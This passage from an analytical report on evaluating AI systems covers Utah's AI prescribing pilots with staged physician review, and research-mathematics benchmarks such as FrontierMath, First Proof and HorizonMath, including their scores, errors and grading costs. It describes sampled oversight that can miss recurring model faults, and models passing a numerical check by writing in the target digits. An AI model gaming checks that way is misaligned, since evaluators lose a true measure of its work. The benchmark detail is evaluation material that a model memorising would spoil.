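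Utah is trying something similar with AI. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its system to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults, with no office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses among preapproved creams and other topical treatments. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's description of three stages:

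| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a monthly sample, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly one. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A severe adverse event returns it to full human review. The Utah office promises that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule".

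The evidence from the early patients will be fairly thin. If none of the first 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%. This much uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which is presumably why the state started with them.

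Reviewing only a sample of cases is also a problem because a fault in a model can recur in every similar case, whereas a resident's mistakes tend to vary from patient to patient. If a physician reviews a random 10% of cases, a fault would have to affect 22 patients before the sample had a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and the physician would still have to notice the fault.

Agreement also needs a baseline, because physicians disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. In 97% of cases, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician saw only the cases the first had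 not approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly asks companies to publish their disagreement rates alongside a measured rate of disagreement between people. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with each other, and that the system generally erred on the side of caution.

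Utah's officials have also narrowed what a good record covers. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but now it needs 250 within each group of medications. In a third pilot, run by Legion Health, the standard rises when physicians move from checking requests in advance to checking them afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

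Critics doubt that supervision should be relaxed at all. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Supervision of residents also becomes episodic, so this objection depends on whether an AI gives less warning than a resident before failing.

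Another complaint is about accountability. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Utah responds that every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence. But according to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, finds Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors that injure patients.

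Testers of research systems could, like these pilots, keep a separate record for each kind of task, set thresholds in advance and return to full checking after a serious failure. They should probably also start a new record whenever the model changes. However, agreement with physicians works as a measure only because a physician can judge an acne prescription. If no specialist can judge a result, testers cannot calculate an agreement rate, and a good record on easier problems cannot replace it.

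### Examining a student who knows more than the examiner

Universities already have some experience of judging research that experts cannot readily check. By the end of a doctorate, a good candidate knows more about the thesis topic than the supervisor, and often more than the examiners.

One precaution is to bring in an examiner from another university, who has no stake in the result and may notice problems the supervisor no longer sees. This transfers well to AI, as long as the examiner is independent of the company that developed it. OpenAI announced its research intern based on its own measurements, while Utah has outside auditors and academic organisations review the pilots' decision logs. A second AI model is less independent than it looks because models can miss the same errors, and a weaker model may judge a stronger one poorly.

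Oral questioning of trainees carries over to AI models only if the examiner changes the questions. Asking a model whether it is sure helps very little. Asking for something checkable works better, such as what the formula predicts in a special case where physicists already know the answer. Schwartz walked Claude through several standard checks of this kind, and each one exposed bugs. An examiner should also challenge some correct steps to see whether the model abandons them.

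Replication is easier with an AI than with a person. A student who repeats a project remembers the first attempt, but a tester can run a model on the same problem 20 times from scratch for the cost of the computing. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the runs may repeat the same mistake. For a claim about the physical world, someone else also needs to repeat the measurement.

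Examiners can also wait to see whether a thesis lasts. If other researchers are still using it ten years later, that is good evidence about both the thesis and its author, whom a university may by then want to promote. An AI's result can also prove its worth over time, but by then the model that produced it will be long out of use, and its successor may have quite different strengths.

AI is also making people harder to assess. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that theorems have been the principal measure of mathematical achievement for decades but are no longer enough on their own. It recommends giving less credit for being first to prove something when AI tools could produce the argument with little work. It also says hiring committees should recognise exposition,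 new questions, work on formal proofs and the maintenance of shared projects, and might ask applicants for explanatory videos.

According to the summit, authors who have not clearly divided up their roles should collectively understand their paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even when a computer has checked the proof. A theorem in a job application from 2026 may be weaker evidence about the applicant than the same theorem would have been in 2016. This is another question of measurement invariance, with students before and after AI as the two groups.

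### A checklist for using the comparison

A tester should be able to answer yes to the following questions before describing an AI system as a student, an intern or a resident.

- Does the claim name a task as well as a trainee? "Completed a second-year physics project with an established method" is a claim that others can test, and "PhD-level" is not.
- Did people at that stage of training do the same task, with similar tools, time and numbers of attempts?
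- Does the evidence come from research tasks, rather than from exams that predict research ability in people?
- Does the report count the interventions, and say how expert the supervisor was?
- Did someone check the parts that looked right, using a method that does not depend on presentation?
- If the tester proposes lighter checking, does the good record come from the same version of the system and the same kind of task?
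- If the claim is that the system learns, did the correction still work in a new session, and does the report say which saved notes the system had?
- Has a named person agreed to answer for the result?

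## Testing against results that people already have

Matthew Schwartz could find Claude's errors because he could have done the calculation himself. Anyone who tests an AI on results that people already have shares this advantage, and many research-level mathematics benchmarks work this way. Some ask questions with a single short answer, such as a number or a formula, which a program compares with the answer key. Others require a whole proof, which referees read. Short answers take almost no effort to mark, but the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

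### Questions that a program can mark

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. One of the questions is how many ways there are to arrange the numbers from 1 to 20 so that the arrangement avoids two given patterns and exactly 30 pairs of numbers are out of order. The answer is a single whole number that anyone is unlikely to guess by luck.

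Two older benchmarks are better known. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, with 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, which has 338 mathematics problems in four tiers and a separate collection of unsolved ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level.

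To build a set like these, a specialist first writes an original question. The Leipzig organisers wanted questions that rest on published research but go beyond what a paper would contain, such as an example too long to print. They ruled out open problems and anything that depends on unpublished work, since a model should not fail just because it had no access to the source. Many contributors found this frustrating and would have preferred to ask about their current research.

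The answer must also be hard to guess. The Leipzig rule was that a reader allowed several guesses should have no realistic chance of getting the answer without working it out, but several questions had only a few possible answers. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the marking program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and awards one point or none.

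The next step is to test the questions on current models. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. The Leipzig organisers were less strict and accepted a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Two AI models judged the answers by comparing them with the contributor's.

Experts then review what is left. In Leipzig, contributors had to write a full solution after the trial, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in their own answer. They could also read and discuss each other's questions.

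The organisers of these tests withhold some questions or answers so that models cannot train on the full test. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions as well as a public one. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems, while the Leipzig group published all its questions but not the answers.

### What happened to the Leipzig questions

Stump and colleagues tested the finished set in four stages.

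| Date in 2026 | Systems | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best system | Still unsolved by any system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 2 in under three weeks. That is too short for a new generation of models to appear, so most of the fall must have come from how the testers used the models they had. In the second stage, they put the questions to the models more times. In the third, they used two versions that reason for much longer, one of which could also search the web and run code.

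Repeated attempts helped because the models were inconsistent. Over 20 attempts at each question, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 27 questions right every time, 25 wrong every time, and the other 48 right on some attempts and wrong on others. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, though only 15% of its attempts were correct. Four questions went unsolved by all nine systems in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts.

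Tools also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions in September with a code interpreter. Without one, and with slightly less thinking effort, it solved 68 and often used up its budget on repeated web searches.

### The trouble with keeping only failures

Testing questions on current models removes those that are too easy, but it also distorts later scores. The tested models score lower than they otherwise would, because the writers chose questions those models had failed. A model that wasn't in the trial is affected less, so it can look better than it is. Many Leipzig contributors added to this effect by revising their questions after seeing the models' replies, even when a question had already passed.

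Luck also affects which questions enter the set. If a model solves a question half the time, it has an even chance of failing the trial, and the question may then be accepted as too hard for it. On the next run, the same model will solve about half of such questions, so its score on them will rise from zero to about half without any improvement in the model.

The worst effect concerns faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will "fail", and the question will pass the trial. Suppose that a share *e* of the candidate questions have a wrong key, and that a model correctly answers a share *s* of the sound ones. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, the share of faulty questions among those that survive is

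e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails will keep a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys as models improve. If 10% of the keys in a batch are wrong, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is 22% for a model that solves 60% of the sound questions and 53% for one that solves 90%.

### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath shows how large this problem can be. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then went through them, and on 12 June the institute released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the changes by tier:

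| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a flawless mathematician would have lost up to a third of the marks on the original version. Some of the later rise in scores is therefore due to Epoch AI correcting the answer key.

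The Leipzig set needed fewer repairs. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems, the authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. Later rounds led authors to correct four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Using models to find errors in the answer key clearly works, but it relies on the models disagreeing with the key. If a model makes the same mistake as the question's author, its answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck the question. Corrections made this way will therefore tend to raise scores.

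### Who has seen the questions

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, when Tier 4 had 48 private problems, OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20.

The held-out problems make it possible to check whether OpenAI's access to the other problems helped its models. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems: five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the problems OpenAI had (11%). Eight solutions are too few to settle the question, but they show no sign of an unfair advantage. The check has since lost its value, because a model that solves nearly every problem must score about the same on both sets.

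Test questions leak over time, even without privileged access. The Leipzig questions had been online for months before the September run, and every model in that run was released after the questions were posted. Many questions rely on the contributors' own recent papers, which are also entering training data. Stump and colleagues expect future models to do better on the set "for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematical ability". They ask readers to treat the dated series of results, rather than any single score, as the finding.

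### Where the scores stand

These were among the leading scores in 2026.

| Benchmark | Score | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64.7% | Claude Mythos Preview, with tools | April |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | 87% | Claude Fable 5 | June |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 98% | GPT-6 Astra | September |
| Leipzig, one attempt | 91% | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | September |

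Anthropic itself reported the figure for Humanity's Last Exam, which is taken from a list in AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic's next models, in June, scored 64.5%, so progress on this test had stalled for the moment. The answer key is probably wrong for some of the remaining questions. The exam's creators reported an expert disagreement rate of roughly 15%, and the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflict with the literature.

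In less than a year, Tier 4 went from very hard to useless for ranking the best systems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra's 98% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and means that the model missed about one of the 43 problems. Later in September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

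### Right answers without good reasons

A short answer can be correct even if the reasoning behind it is not. Another Leipzig question asks for a formula that generates a sequence of numbers. A system can count the first dozen cases by brute force, find a formula that fits them and submit it. If the formula is right, the system gets full marks, though it has given no reason to believe that the pattern continues, and in research people usually want that reason.

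Many research questions also have only two possible answers. Of the ten unpublished problems in First Proof's second set, four can be answered yes or no, so random guessing would get two of them right on average. One of the four asks whether a certain family of shapes can always be shrunk to a point. The mathematicians who posed it spent two or three hours trying to prove something close to "yes", then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. If a system answered only "no", that would be almost no evidence of whether it could find a counterexample.

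Other problems have no tidy answer. In one from the same set, several biased coins each have a weight, the weights add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability *p*. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove that this holds when *p* is at most 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it for the full range up to one third might be as hard as a famous conjecture. The system ProofCouncil did not find their argument, but it proved the inequality for two infinite families of values, one of which appeared to be new. It also found counterexamples for nearly all values above one third. All three referees judged the work correct and passed it. A program with an answer key could not have graded this work, because neither the contributors nor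 ProofCouncil had the complete answer.

### First Proof's three batches

First Proof's method changed a good deal over 2026.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Systems marked | None formally | 4 | 5 |
| Marking | Informal online discussion | One verdict on a four-step scale | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |

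In February Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research with encrypted answers, and released the solutions about a week later. Anybody could take part in any way they liked, so the results could not be compared. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment", and that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

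The organisers ran everything themselves for the second batch. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider stored nothing, and not to work for AI companies during the project. Each contributor wrote down in advance what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find, and another expert refereed the human solution. In a trial in April, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had 30 minutes for each problem and solved none of the final ten.

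First Proof's scores thus have the same selection effect as the short-answer tests. The organisers could not include GPT-5.5 Pro in the trial because OpenAI offered it only with data storage. A month later it was one of the four systems in the actual test, and it solved several problems that a weaker model from the same family had failed.

Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help, on computers that First Proof controlled. The review was double-blind. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that referees would not know which system had written them, and the systems' developers did not know who the referees were. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

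The contributors' notes on difficulty were a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve. Larry Guth had solved his geometry problem in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Three specialists had taken four to five weeks to solve a problem about random heat flow. One system solved it by a different method, which impressed the referees.

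Problem selection and refereeing for the third batch followed the same pattern, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes. The main change was that referees now scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. If a sound proof earns 1 and a worthless one earns −1, a system that estimates its proof has a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it should submit only when *p* is above one half. Before this change, there was no penalty for submitting a bad proof, even though a referee would spend hours reading it.

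### The October results

| System | What it is | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic harness around GPT-6 Astra and other models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model, with a single prompt for each problem | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic harness around two OpenAI models | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Harness around the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

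According to First Proof, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and Astra solved seven, so the two additional solutions cost an extra $1,852, or $926 each. In June the corresponding costs were $3,200 and $117, so both had become much cheaper as well as better. These figures don't show whether the difference between nine and seven would hold up over another ten problems.

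Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Humanize spent about $2,000 on its ten failed attempts, and every solution contained major errors. The referees thought Kimi K3 was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model ten months earlier. First Proof notes that this gap is far wider than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks.

Siege was the only system to use the option of not answering. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege withheld five solutions and got three of the other five right. The negative marks give a system a reason to withhold solutions, but the headline count out of ten removes that reason by treating a withheld solution the same as a wrong one. Someone reading the output would want to know both how many problems a system solved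 and what share of its submissions were right. Siege got 60% of its submissions right, compared with 40% for MerLean.

Separate marks also reveal citation problems that a single verdict had hidden. In June, referees found such problems in eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten solutions, including missing references and cited papers that did not support the claim. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the June and October results into one success rate, because both the test problems and the marking changed.

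### How far the referees agreed

Referees usually agreed on whether a proof was sound. On the first problem in the June batch, every referee passed the same three solutions and rejected the fourth, which tried to prove a false statement. They differed only over whether one of the three was "essentially flawless" or needed minor revisions. On the weighted-coins problem, the three referees who passed ProofCouncil's solution all rejected another system's attempt and gave a counterexample to one of its main steps.

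The difficult cases lie between minor and major revisions, which in June was the line between passing and failing. The organisers told referees to ask whether they were so sure a specialist could fix the error that they would not need to see the correction. Two careful referees can easily disagree about that. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the system's developers, counts six correct solutions in June. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the total as "six or seven" because some answers were borderline. First Proof's October announcement implies seven, since it credits ProofCouncil with two more than last time. A score on ten research problems can therefore be uncertain by a point because of grading alone, apart from any effect of luck.

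The October rule of averaging the scores doesn't remove this uncertainty. If one of two referees gives a proof full marks and the other gives it zero, the average is 0.5 and the proof passes.

The referees were also only partly independent. They worked together in one place for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, though each had to reach their own verdict. One referee of the geometry problem, evidently its contributor Richard Schwartz, called it "pretty shocking" that a solution had left out his paper. A contributor is the person most likely to notice copying, but also has a personal stake in judging it.

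First Proof publishes the referee reports, so other researchers can use them to test automatic markers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this, but keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the borderline proofs, where an automatic marker would be most likely to go wrong.

### IMProofBench and the choice to keep problems private

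First Proof uses each problem once and then publishes everything, whereas IMProofBench, an older benchmark of research-level proofs from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, keeps its problems private. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 question authors and 13 reviewers, and an early version of the benchmark had 39 problems. Because the problems stay secret, the team can give them to each new model and follow progress on a fixed set, which First Proof cannot do. However, outsiders have to trust the team's problems and marks. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises IMProofBench for this, and First Proof for being small and slow to mark.

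Several members of the IMProofBench team also built ProofCouncil and entered it in First Proof, where it was judged by people who had no part in building it.

Keeping results secret does not reduce the amount of marking. Even when a model attempts an old problem, it writes a new proof, and an expert has to read it.

### The cost in expert hours

Thirty referees met for two days in June and another thirty in October. If each worked eight hours a day, each meeting took 480 hours of referees' time. That is about 12 hours for each of the 39 solutions marked in June and about 11 for each of the 45 in October. These figures exclude the time spent writing the problems, refereeing the human solutions and editing the reports.

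Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", and First Proof pays its referees. Part of the difficulty is the uneven detail that Tao complained of. The AI systems sometimes justified the hardest step only by referring to "standard arguments", so referees have to work out for themselves whether the argument exists. Two days is still fast compared with the half a year or more that journals typically take to review a proof.

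Marking this test costs far more than running it. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce and took roughly 107 hours to referee. Even at $50 an hour, the refereeing would cost more than $5,000.

It also rules out the repeated attempts that were informative in Leipzig. In the second stage there, three models gave 3,527 answers, and programs could mark them all. If each answer had been a proof that took an expert 12 hours to check, one full-time referee would have needed about 21 years. Proof-based tests are therefore small, and their organisers usually see only one attempt at each problem.

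Anyone who tests a new system after the referees have finished needs a substitute for them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a later run of its own system, Ansatz, on the October problems. A second language model compared the results with the published answers. The paper calls these checks "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so in effect they turn a proof test back into a short-answer test. Asking a model to referee the whole proof also has problems. *QEDBench* (2026) reports that the usual ways of using a language model as a judge correlate poorly with expert judgment, even on proofs at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses.

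First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027. In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the next set will have to be harder if it is to tell the best systems apart. The page limit for the human proofs has already risen from 5 to 12, and longer proofs will take the referees longer to read.

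## Setting problems that nobody has solved

First Proof needs harder problems for each new batch, but its contributors can only supply problems they have already solved. Using unsolved problems removes this limit, because no examiner has to find the answer first. A model also cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and any success is a new result. However, the tester has no answer key, and how they check answers without one largely determines which problems the test can include.

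AI companies announce solutions to open problems, but these announcements are a poor measure of what AI can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the reasons, most of which come from Tao. Companies publicise successes but not failures, and they often leave out how much they spent and how much mathematicians helped. It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Nobody runs competing models on the same problems. A tester who fixes the problems and the budget in advance can count the failures too and give other models the same test.

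### Objects that a program can check

The simplest replacement for an answer key is a program that checks proposed solutions. This works when solutions are much harder to find than to check (a wide "generator-verifier gap").

Latin squares are a good example. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two of these squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols exactly once. When the problem was added to a benchmark, nobody knew whether three squares of order 10 could all be orthogonal to one another. But a computer can check three proposed grids in a fraction of a second, because it only has to check 60 rows and columns and 300 pairs of symbols.

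The problem comes from HorizonMath, a benchmark that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. It has 113 problems, including ten solved ones for calibration. AI agents searched the literature for candidates, and experts narrowed the list. Some problems require a new mathematical object, some require beating a published record, and others require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal.

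The check is weakest for the formulas. A program accepts a formula if its value agrees with the reference to 20 digits, or fewer if the reference is less precise. A coincidental match is very unlikely, because if the digits behaved randomly, a search through a billion formulas would have about one chance in 100 billion of finding one. But a model can also get the digits right by writing them into the formula or by computing the number numerically, and neither explains where the number comes from. A second language model therefore screens the answers for forbidden operations. It rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, that had passed the numerical check. If they had been accepted, those 50 answers alone would have given the system a score of 44%.

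GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, had the best real score, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, so the model solved six of the 103 previously unsolved ones, about 6%. Experts verified all six solutions. One is a formula for an integral from a calculation about spinors, and it agrees with the reference value to 140 digits.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems relies more on people to choose the problems. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. According to *About FrontierMath*, each problem must interest mathematicians and have resisted serious attempts, and each has its own program for checking solutions. A pilot in January 2026 had 14 problems, and by the end of July there were 50. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at every problem.

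Some of these programs also accept strong evidence in place of proof. If mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the checker tests it on unsolved cases too large for a brute-force search.

Writing the checkers is slow and error-prone. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. One, listed in the pilot as a potential breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one. Epoch AI sells access to the checkers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of September. A company with access can test as many candidate answers as it likes, while everyone else has to send answers to Epoch AI.

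Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, so it records who solved what instead of giving a percentage score. Assigning credit has turned out to be difficult. In August a team found a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. One member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI credited humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, although three people had worked on it with Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*).

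### What this kind of test leaves out

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which gives a checker no object to examine. In the editors' commentary to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have the right form for the benchmark, because a checker could examine a single misplaced zero, but a proof would not. The most famous AI result of 2026 was therefore ineligible.

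Romik also predicted that AI breakthroughs over the following year would be fairly short and skew heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. That prediction failed within months. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. A test limited to such objects would have missed most of what the model could do.

A program can also only confirm that an object works, not that no such object exists, so if none exists, every system fails. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems, or 5 to 20, have no solution that its checkers could accept. Nobody knows which ones, so, as Litt says, we will never know when the benchmark is saturated.

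Building theories, finding good definitions and explaining known results also fall outside, since none of them produces an object that a program can approve.

### Accepting formal proofs

A tester who states each conjecture in Lean can include general statements and let a model prove either the conjecture or its negation. The question is then fair even if the conjecture is false, but not if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove it.

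The largest test of this kind is OEIS Open, with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Researchers at Google DeepMind collected 2,649 open conjectures, had the company's Gemini model choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automatic proof, and then left out eight for technical reasons. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave several models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $50. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, settling 147 (30%). Claude Fable 5, with $200 per conjecture, settled 44 of a random sample of 100. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so a score on this test is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

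These high scores partly reflect how obscure the conjectures are. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia lists no references or links about the sequence. Adamczewski also used the Lean statements unchanged, and some probably contain errors that make them easier to settle.

The DeepMind team had a similar problem with its results on questions by Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a search system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and staff had formalised in Lean by then, and it settled nine. But the list included parts and variants of a problem as separate statements. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom regard only four of those as unambiguously resolved. The 2.5%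 success rate therefore applies to statements that somebody happened to have formalised, and is little guide to performance on important problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He had criticised people for treating the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős he chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

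The 68 conjectures are not fully independent. Three concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each possible answer, so a proof of any one would settle all three. Another seven conjectures concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and a single new idea might settle several of them.

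Each model works alone and gets one attempt at each conjecture. The attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours. The model has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. An answer counts if a proof checker called Comparator accepts it as a Lean proof of the exact statement or its negation.

When the benchmark came out on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had settled two of the 68 problems (3%). Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had settled none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, had also settled none. Fable 5 had settled 44% of the OEIS sample with a smaller budget, which shows how much a score on open problems depends on who chooses them.

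One of Astra's two successes was problem 126, which concerns how many primes divide the sum of at least one pair from a set of *n* different positive whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that this number grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. For a set of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000.

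Two successes are too few to rank models with much confidence, but Epoch AI ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets. The table combines those runs with the official one.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
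| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra settled problems 74 and 126 every time, so its official score was probably not luck. The score could easily have been 4%, though, because Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run. Epoch AI did not count that result because the attempt cost $405 at the model's real prices. OpenAI had not yet published those prices during the run, and Epoch AI's software had been calculating costs at about half the real rate.

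Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that, whatever fraction you choose, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

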